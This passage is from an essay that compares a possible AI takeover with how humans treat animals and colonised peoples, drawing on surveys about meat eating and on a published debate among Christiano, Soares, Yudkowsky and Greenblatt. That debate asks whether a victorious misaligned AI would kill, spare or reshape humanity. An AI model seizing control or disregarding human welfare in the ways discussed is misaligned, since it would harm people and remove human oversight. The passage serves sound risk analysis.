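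Colonial history, however, suggests that severe harm doesn't require a large gap in capability. Europeans were no more intelligent than the peoples they conquered. They had better guns and ships, more money and often immunity to the diseases they carried. This gap was tiny compared with the one between humans and chickens, yet colonisers did many of the kinds of harm that people do to animals. In the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium from 1885 to 1908, his agents took hostages and burned villages to force people to gather rubber. Historians think that millions died, but there was no census to support an exact figure. In Tasmania, settlers wanted pasture for sheep, and the Aboriginal population fell from several thousand when the settlers arrived in 1803 to a few hundred within about thirty years. Some people today descend from the survivors.

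Even a small difference in bargaining power affected the terms. In 1840 the British signed a treaty with Māori chiefs in New Zealand, where Māori had muskets and far outnumbered the settlers. The British signed none with the Aboriginal Tasmanians, who had neither advantage. The treaty didn't stop colonists from taking most Māori land over the following decades, but Māori still use it in court.

These cases are a warning for anyone who finds farmed animals too remote a comparison. But colonisers had human motives, including greed, a wish for status and contempt for foreigners, and an AI might have none of them. Colonised people helped end colonial rule by striking, fighting, organising and shaming their rulers in front of other countries, which they could do because the gap between them and their rulers was small. Similar cruelty could occur across a much larger gap, where these forms of resistance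 probably wouldn't be possible.

Governments and companies come closest to AI in one respect, because people built them. They have no appetites, and they pursue their aims through rules and routines that no single employee controls. Cigarette companies had good evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused cancer, but they denied it in public for decades, and nobody there had to hate smokers for that to happen. Governments later taxed and restricted cigarettes, so people eventually got some control over what they had built.

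Korea shows that governments can treat their citizens very differently even when the gap in power between government and citizen is about the same. The peninsula was one country until 1945, and then two governments took over people with the same language and history. Both governments could overpower any individual citizen. South Koreans lived under dictators for much of the next forty years, then forced them out, and have been able to vote out their leaders since. North Koreans have never forced out their rulers, who have imprisoned and starved them on a vast scale. Many other things differed, including the countries' allies and economic systems. But the contrast fits Pettit's account, in which citizens need some way to check a government's power and can't just hope for a benevolent one.

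Unlike an AI, a government or a company is made of people, who can refuse orders or leak documents. Some of the evidence against the cigarette companies came from people who had worked for them.

### Treating animals well as a precedent

Some people conclude from the comparison that humans should treat animals well, because a more capable AI will either copy how humans treat animals or judge humans by it. If they were right, the treatment of animals would help cause the AI's behaviour, and premise 4 would hardly matter.

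The copying version of the argument depends on AI systems learning a general rule about how to treat weaker beings, and the evidence for that is limited. These systems also learn from text about how people treat animals, not from the treatment itself. Brazilek and Tidmarsh made a small model more compassionate with a few thousand computer-generated documents, without any change in how people treated animals.

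Van Belle defends the judging version. He asks whether people would start behaving better if alien ships were due to reach Earth in 2040, having picked up every broadcast and scanned the whole internet. He considers a sentient superintelligence far more likely than the aliens and expects it would evaluate humanity similarly. His sample scorecard covers only how humans have developed AI. He gives them high marks for the money invested and a minus for the purposes their systems serve. He writes that a fuller scorecard would include how people treat each other and other species.

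Critics in online discussions reasonably ask why an AI would care about how humans treat "other animals" in particular, rather than how they treat all living things, all beings that can do mathematics, or all machines less capable than themselves. By that last standard, people should worry about how they treat their phones. Defenders usually answer that animals can feel pain. That is a reason to treat animals well whether or not anyone builds an AI, but it doesn't explain why an AI would care about pain. To an AI that doesn't, "beings that feel pain" is as arbitrary a category as "other animals".

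The critics also argue that if designers can make an AI care about suffering, they can presumably make it care about humans directly, and people could then go on eating chicken without any risk from the AI. If designers can't control what it cares about, the critics say, there is no reason to expect it to care about chickens.

The best answer to the dilemma is that designers may have partial control over an AI's values. Even if they can't specify those values exactly, they may be able to push the AI towards concern for anything that can suffer, and this broad concern may be easier to instil than a narrow one. An AI that cared about suffering in general would also protect humans. It might think badly of people who ran chicken sheds, but a compassionate AI would have little reason to make them suffer for it. This is an argument for training AI to be compassionate, and closing the sheds would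 help only if it made that training easier.

Another answer defines the class by relative power. The AI might one day meet a more capable AI, perhaps its own successor, and would then be the weaker party. It therefore has reason to care about the class of weaker parties in the power of stronger ones, which includes chickens, humans and possibly itself. Van Belle calls the resulting principle "recurprocity", under which a being that treats its inferiors well can hope for the same from its superiors.

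Some invented numbers show how much such an AI would have to believe. Suppose it would gain 1 unit by taking what humans have. It sees a 10 per cent chance of meeting a stronger AI, whose bad treatment would cost it 100 units. Let d be the amount by which the chance of good treatment is higher if it spares humans than if it doesn't. Sparing humans is then worth:

0.1 × 100 × d = 10d

It pays if 10d is more than 1, so d has to exceed 0.1.

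There are two reasons why d might be above zero. The stronger AI might learn what the weaker one did and reward it or copy it. Or the two might reason so similarly that one AI's decision to spare its inferiors is evidence that the other will do the same, even if neither learns of the other's decision. Decision theorists disagree about whether this second reason should count. Under causal decision theory it doesn't, because only an act's effects matter. Under evidential decision theory it does, because an act is judged by what one should expect on learning that one has done it. On the evidential view, d might be large for two AIs that run nearly the same software and almost zero for two that different developers had trained in different ways.

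The argument also depends on how much an AI would give up by sparing humans. An AI with the resources of a solar system might give up only 0.01 units by leaving people the Earth, and d would then need to exceed only 0.001. The argument therefore works best for an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by being kind.

But even if the argument succeeds, it gives the AI a reason to treat humans well no matter how they have treated chickens. Our treatment of animals would matter only under a harsher rule, by which each being gets the treatment it gave to those below it. Such a rule would give everyone a motive to be kind. But an AI that enforced it by mistreating humans would be mistreating its own inferiors, and a stronger AI that followed the same rule would punish it in turn. The first AI would also punish babies and lifelong vegetarians unless it judged people individually. Van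 Belle thinks it would judge them individually, because he expects beings that are more sentient to make finer moral distinctions.

Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports his principles, and he calls his confidence in each one subjective. He gives high ratings to both recurprocity and the principle that an ASI will put its own needs above those of beings it considers less sentient, but he doesn't say which takes precedence when they conflict. Some farmers believe in the Golden Rule and still cage their hens, which suggests that the second often does.

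### Choosing by cause

Reichenbach's narrowest reference class is empty, and counting cases can give almost any answer. A better rule is to prefer the class in which the same causes are at work, even if its members look nothing like an AI or a human. The causes that matter most are what the stronger party wants, how much it cares about the weaker one, and whether anybody can stop it. Nobody yet knows what these will be for an advanced AI, so the right class depends on the kind of AI that people build. A forecast is therefore incomplete until it is made conditional on what the AI is like, which is Hájek's point in practice.

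For an AI that wanted land and energy, cared little about people and didn't need them, the best comparisons are wild animals that lost their habitat and colonised people, such as the Aboriginal Tasmanians, who lost their land to settlers. Each comparison has a flaw that the other lacks. The wild animals couldn't negotiate or organise as people can. The Tasmanians could, but the settlers' fear and contempt made their treatment worse, and an AI might feel neither.

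If an AI, or its owners, still needed human labour, forced labour in the colonies would be the closest comparison, and working animals a more distant one. Once they no longer needed it, the horses that tractors replaced would be a better comparison.

An economy run by many competing AI systems, none of them hostile, would have most in common with companies and governments that don't answer to the people they affect. Industrial farms are also relevant, but only as evidence of how price competition affects those who can't leave.

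Babies, frail old people and pets are the right comparison only if developers succeed in making an AI that cares about people. Frail old people are probably the closest match, because they are adults with their own plans and opinions, and their carers can protect them while making their decisions for them.

Pests and laboratory animals remain useful comparisons, but only in narrow cases. An AI that faced sabotage might treat the saboteurs as people treat rats in a grain store, and one that needed to study humans might treat some of them as researchers treat mice. An AI's likely motives resemble people's motives for farming chickens less than their motives toward almost any other animal in the table, though Hinton offered the farmed chicken as the way to learn what life is like below the top.

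## How far weak concern has protected animals

An AI could have no use for people's bodies or work and still care slightly about people. Many humans care slightly about animals, wishing them well but wanting other things more. How those animals have fared is evidence about how well slight goodwill protects a weaker party, which is a narrower question than whether an AI would farm people.

### What people say, buy and vote for

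Animal advocates often say that 87 per cent of American adults think farm animals feel pain much as humans do. The figure comes from a Sentience Institute report, *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017). In October 2017, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,094 US adults, in a sample balanced to match the census, whether they agreed that "Farmed animals have roughly the same ability to feel pain and discomfort as humans." Of those who gave an opinion, 87.3 per cent agreed. When the institute repeated the survey in 2020 with 1,113 adults, the share was 91.7 per cent, according to *Animals, Food, and Technology Survey 2020* by Faunalytics, a non-profit that does research for animal advocates.

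Other answers in the 2017 survey make it hard to take at face value. In the survey, 47.4 per cent of respondents supported a ban on slaughterhouses, though polls usually find that only about one American in twenty is vegetarian. And 97.5 per cent agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do about it. Most of the statements were worded in favour of animals, and Anthis explains that the researchers worded few the other way to avoid confusing people. Respondents who tend to agree with whatever they read would therefore have appeared to support protecting animals.

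Four proposed bans have failed in real votes, by widely varying margins. In November 2022 the voters of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, rejected a ban on new slaughterhouses by only 52 per cent to 48, according to Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. The margin looks close to the survey result, but the campaign's backers mainly wanted to keep a plant out of their city. Wider bans have done worse. Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming in 2022 by about 63 per cent to 37. In 2024 about 64 per cent of voters in Denver voted against closing the city's slaughterhouse, and about 85 per cent in Sonoma County, California, voted against banning large livestock farms.

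What people buy is even further from their stated attitudes. Three quarters of the 2017 respondents said the meat, eggs and milk they bought usually came from animals treated humanely. But Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* reports that 99 per cent of American farmed animals are on factory farms, so most of them must be mistaken.

Some of the gap comes from ignorance. Hatcheries kill male chicks of egg-laying breeds soon after they hatch because they will never lay eggs. ASPCA's *Research and Surveys on Food & Farming Systems*, a collection from a large American animal charity, reports that 78 per cent of Americans had never heard of this. When researchers describe such practices, most people object. In a Faunalytics survey reported by Sentient Media, a news outlet that covers farming, 84 per cent found grinding male chicks alive unacceptable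 and 81 per cent said the same of docking piglets' tails.

Ignorance doesn't fully explain the gap between people's concern for animals and how they treat them. American shops have sold eggs labeled "cage-free" for years, yet most American hens still live in cages.

### The meat paradox

People care about animals and eat them anyway, which psychologists call the meat paradox. The leading explanation draws on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. A meat eater can relieve this discomfort by giving up meat or by deciding that cows don't feel much.

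In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave some people dried beef to eat and others dried nuts, then asked them about animals. The beef eaters felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and rated a cow's moral status lower.

Bastian et al. (2012), in *Don't mind meat?*, followed with three studies. In the first, students rated 32 animals and thought the ones they would eat had less capacity for things such as fear, pleasure and memory. In the second, 66 students saw pictures of a cow and a sheep, one captioned as going to another paddock and the other to an abattoir. They credited the one bound for the abattoir with less of a mind. In the third, people who expected to eat meat shortly rated the animal's mind lower, and those who rated it lower felt less bad.

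The results have held up fairly well. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat eaters. The correlation between how edible people considered an animal and how much mind they attributed to it was −0.45, against −0.42 in the original. The caption about the abattoir lowered ratings of the animal's mind by 0.30 standard deviations, against 0.40 in the original. Jacobs and colleagues didn't repeat the last study, which is the most direct test of dissonance. They also mention a looser replication by another team that found no link between an animal's perceived mind and whether people would eat it.

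*Meating of the Minds* (Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024) found an even smaller effect. Its 311 American meat eaters first chose a meat dish to cook in the coming week, then saw a cow or pig either standing in a field or on its way to becoming food. The average rating of the animal's mental capacity fell from 4.84 to 4.64 on a seven-point scale, or 0.15 standard deviations. People who denied more of the animal's mind didn't feel measurably better or worse, which fits poorly with the dissonance account.

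A difference of a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale is too small to explain why people who think cows suffer still eat them. Even while looking at the animal bound for slaughter, Tan and colleagues' participants rated its mind above the middle of the scale. Denial may make eating meat more comfortable, but most people seem to eat it without changing their beliefs about animals much. This is the more worrying finding for the comparison with AI, because a stronger party might understand that the weaker one suffers, wish that it didn't, and carry on.

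### Cages, eagles and whales

Concern for animals has nevertheless brought about a good deal of change. Every American state makes some cruelty to animals a crime, and a person who beats a dog to death can go to prison. But many of these laws exempt common farming practices, so farmers largely decide what counts as cruelty on a farm. In *Most Americans Oppose These Cruel ‘Standard’ Factory Farming Practices*, Farm Sanctuary hopes that evidence of public disapproval could end the exemption for some practices. The 1958 federal law requiring humane slaughter has never covered poultry, which make up most of the land animals that Americans kill for food.

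Voters have been more willing to protect hens. About 78 per cent of Massachusetts voters backed a ban on selling eggs from caged hens in 2016, and about 63 per cent of California voters backed a similar law in 2018. The European Union has banned the barest cages since 2012. Around 2010, more than 90 per cent of American hens lived in cages. Faunalytics later put the share at about 60 per cent, and it has probably fallen since.

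When Massachusetts voted to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, fewer than one in five American hens lived outside a cage, so many people must have voted against eggs they were still buying. This may have been hypocrisy, but they may also have thought a law would achieve more than their own purchases. One shopper who pays extra changes the lives of two or three hens, while a law changes the lives of millions and protects farmers who switch to cage-free housing from losing contracts to those who don't.

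The most encouraging cases involve wild animals. In 1963 observers counted 417 nesting pairs of bald eagles in the United States outside Alaska, and by 2019 there were about 71,000. Humpback whales off eastern South America fell to roughly 450 in the 1950s and have recovered to about 25,000. Neither recovery cost much. Farmers could switch from DDT, the insecticide that thinned the eagles' eggshells, to other chemicals, and most countries stopped commercial whaling only after petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil.

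### When concern wins

Concern for animals has tended to protect them where kindness required little sacrifice or where people could see the animal and liked it, and to fail where harming them was profitable. This pattern is close to a truism, since people do more of anything that requires less sacrifice. It is informative only if we ask which of these conditions matters most and how small the sacrifice has to be.

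The case of caged hens suggests that people don't have to like an animal to protect it. Few voters had ever met a caged hen, and conservation campaigns don't feature them, but most voters were evidently willing to pay an extra two cents an egg for hens to be kept in aviaries.

The vaquita's decline suggests that people's liking for an animal isn't enough to protect it. The vaquita is a small porpoise from the Gulf of California with dark rings round its eyes, and people who hear about it want to save it. Only about ten are left. They drown in illegal nets set for the totoaba, a fish whose swim bladder sells for thousands of dollars in China. Protecting the vaquita would cost the world almost nothing, but the people who set the nets would lose their best source of income.

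Lewis Bollard, who wrote *What could AI mean for animals?* while running the farm animal programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, says that the world could already afford to end factory farming "many times over; we just choose not to." His examples are choices made by the meat industry. It quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanised slaughter, which saved money, but has mostly ignored inventions that would only benefit the animals, such as a way of sexing eggs before they hatch to avoid killing male chicks. Bollard doubts that an industry unwilling to pay for air conditioning or fire sprinklers will buy sensors to keep its animals happy.

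American incomes have roughly quadrupled since 1950, after inflation. People can now far more easily afford to treat chickens well, yet chickens' lives have gotten worse. So wealth alone doesn't turn slight concern into protection. Protection depends on the cost to whoever makes the decision, and in a competitive market even a very small cost can be too high unless a rule binds everyone.

### A little sunlight

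In 2023, Soares and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI, argued at length online about whether slight concern would be enough to protect humans from an AI. Christiano thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, but he objected to Soares and Yudkowsky's near certainty that everyone would die.

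Christiano guessed that an AI in control of the solar system and beyond would gain somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everybody. An AI that cared nothing about people would kill them even for that small gain, but one that cared a tiny amount might not.

Yudkowsky made a similar estimate the following year in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction. But Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault then had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune was $77, but he will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky says that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

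The cost of sparing people can be compared with the cost of sparing animals. Suppose an American with an income of $50,000 spends $1,000 a year on meat, eggs and milk, and keeping the animals outdoors would raise the cost of these foods by half. She would then pay $500 more a year, though both food figures are assumptions and the true cost could easily be double or half that. She eats about 280 eggs a year, so two cents an egg comes to $5.60.

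| Act of kindness | Cost | Share of the giver's resources |
|---|---|---|
| Give up cheap meat, eggs and milk | $500 a year | 1 in 100 |
| Buy eggs from an aviary | $5.60 a year | About 1 in 9,000 |
| Leave Earth its sunlight | A gap in the collectors | About 1 in 2.2 billion |

Scaled to her income, the AI's sacrifice would be about 0.002 cents a year. Giving up cheap meat costs about 22 million times as much.

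This supports Christiano's argument. The survival of industrial farming shows that most people care too little about farm animals to give up 1% of their income for them, but it isn't evidence that they would refuse to give up one part in two billion, the fraction in the AI's case. Humanity's income is about $110 trillion a year. If ending industrial farming cost that fraction of it, about $55,000 a year, a single donor would have paid for it decades ago. Charities for farm animals already spend a few hundred million dollars a year, thousands of times as much.

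The dentist's case also shows a weakness in the argument. Humanity includes billions of people with their own money, so a cheap good deed can happen if just one eccentric wants to do it. A single AI, or a million copies of one, might not have that desire. Christiano answers that if an AI's preferences are a messy collection from many sources, as human preferences are, some of them are more likely to be kind.

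### When the price goes up

Sparing humans would take little sacrifice from an AI that had already won, but it might take a large one from an AI that was still fighting. Christiano himself thought that conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI that delayed its plans by a few days would lose almost nothing over billions of years, but if a rival used those days to get ahead, it could lose most of what it hoped to gain. Egg farmers face similar competition, and the farm record suggests that slight concern rarely protects animals under such pressure without a rule that binds competitors. AI systems might agree on such a rule among themselves, but humans would have no vote on it.

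Even an AI that had taken control without rivals might fail to act on a small wish to spare people. Ryan Greenblatt considers this in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. He says people and organisations almost never do a good job on priorities that are tiny, need few resources and are unconnected with their other work, though he thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better. He puts the chance that a victorious AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 20 per cent, which leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that it exists and is enough. After allowing for deaths during the takeover, he expects about half of humanity to die and puts the chance of outright extinction at about 25 per cent. He calls the notes low-effort,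 and the figures are guesses.

In the comment *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, a reader disputes a step that both Christiano and Greenblatt rely on. Someone who cares slightly about something can still spend nothing on it. For example, a person who likes the opera a little less than the cinema may never go to the opera, because a film is the better choice every evening. Greenblatt replied that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

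Mild concern for chickens usually gets them nothing in the supermarket, because shoppers buy the cheaper packet every week. National parks and whale treaties secure a small, steady share of resources for animals, because people set them up once and then mostly leave them alone. An AI's concern for humans could resemble either case, depending on whether the AI repeatedly weighed each person's land and energy against other uses or treated human survival as settled.

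### Whether it would care at all

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that an AI would have even this much concern, but Christiano thinks humans are evidence against their view. Humans are the only highly capable minds anybody has observed, and they spend more than a millionth of their resources helping weak creatures that can do nothing for them. Christiano therefore found it odd to be 90 per cent sure that AI would spend less than a trillionth. As Soares restated the argument, one might start with a 50 per cent chance that the next kind of mind would also be a little kind. Arguments about human peculiarities could perhaps lower that to 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent.

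Yudkowsky has listed about ten such peculiarities, including the need to trade favours and the habit of understanding other people by imagining their feelings. Christiano used the list to argue the opposite. If ten unrelated accidents each made humans a bit kinder, other minds would probably have accidents of their own that did the same. AI systems also learn by imitating people, and developers reward them for treating people well. He took seriously the counterargument that AI training differs from evolution, which shaped human kindness while humans were not very clever and then had little time to remove it. Developers go on training an AI as it becomes more capable, and if kindness kept lowering its score, the training might eventually remove it.

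How humans treat animals supports Christiano's claim that kindness to the powerless exists. It is weaker evidence that other powerful minds would be kind, because human kindness to whales and cruelty to chickens both come from one kind of powerful mind.

### Care on the carer's terms

Soares further objected that if an AI did care a little about humans, it would do so in its own way, and its other preferences would shape the result. He wrote that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He thought most people offered power over a weaker species would improve it to their own taste.

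In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that people who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least give anaesthetic to animals that parasites eat alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise edit them first. Or it might grant every human wish without safeguards, including the first wish for everyone's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. They offer these scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts.

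People have harmed animals even while caring about them. French bulldogs are among the most popular dogs in the world, and the people who adore them have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. Conservationists shot well over 100,000 goats in the Galápagos Islands to save the plants that giant tortoises eat. In 2024 the American government approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years because they are crowding out the rarer spotted owl. The people behind such plans care about owls, but as species. An AI that cared about humans in that sense could let nearly everybody die and still consider humanity saved, as long as it kept a healthy population of 10,000.

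Christiano thought Soares was making kindness look harder than it is. Most people who tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated it would try something else. They wouldn't need a complete theory of what the creatures ought to want in order to avoid killing them. Unlike owls, people could also tell an AI what they wanted, but that would protect them only if the AI cared about letting them decide. Dog breeders have known for years that flat-faced puppies struggle to breathe, but they keep breeding them because buyers like the look.

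By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved slightly towards the view that a random misaligned AI might care about existing people and keep them, but warp them into something it preferred, as humans did with the bulldog. He thought Christiano's argument supported giving this outcome a chance of at least one in a thousand. The two remained far apart, since Christiano considered death after a takeover about as likely as not.
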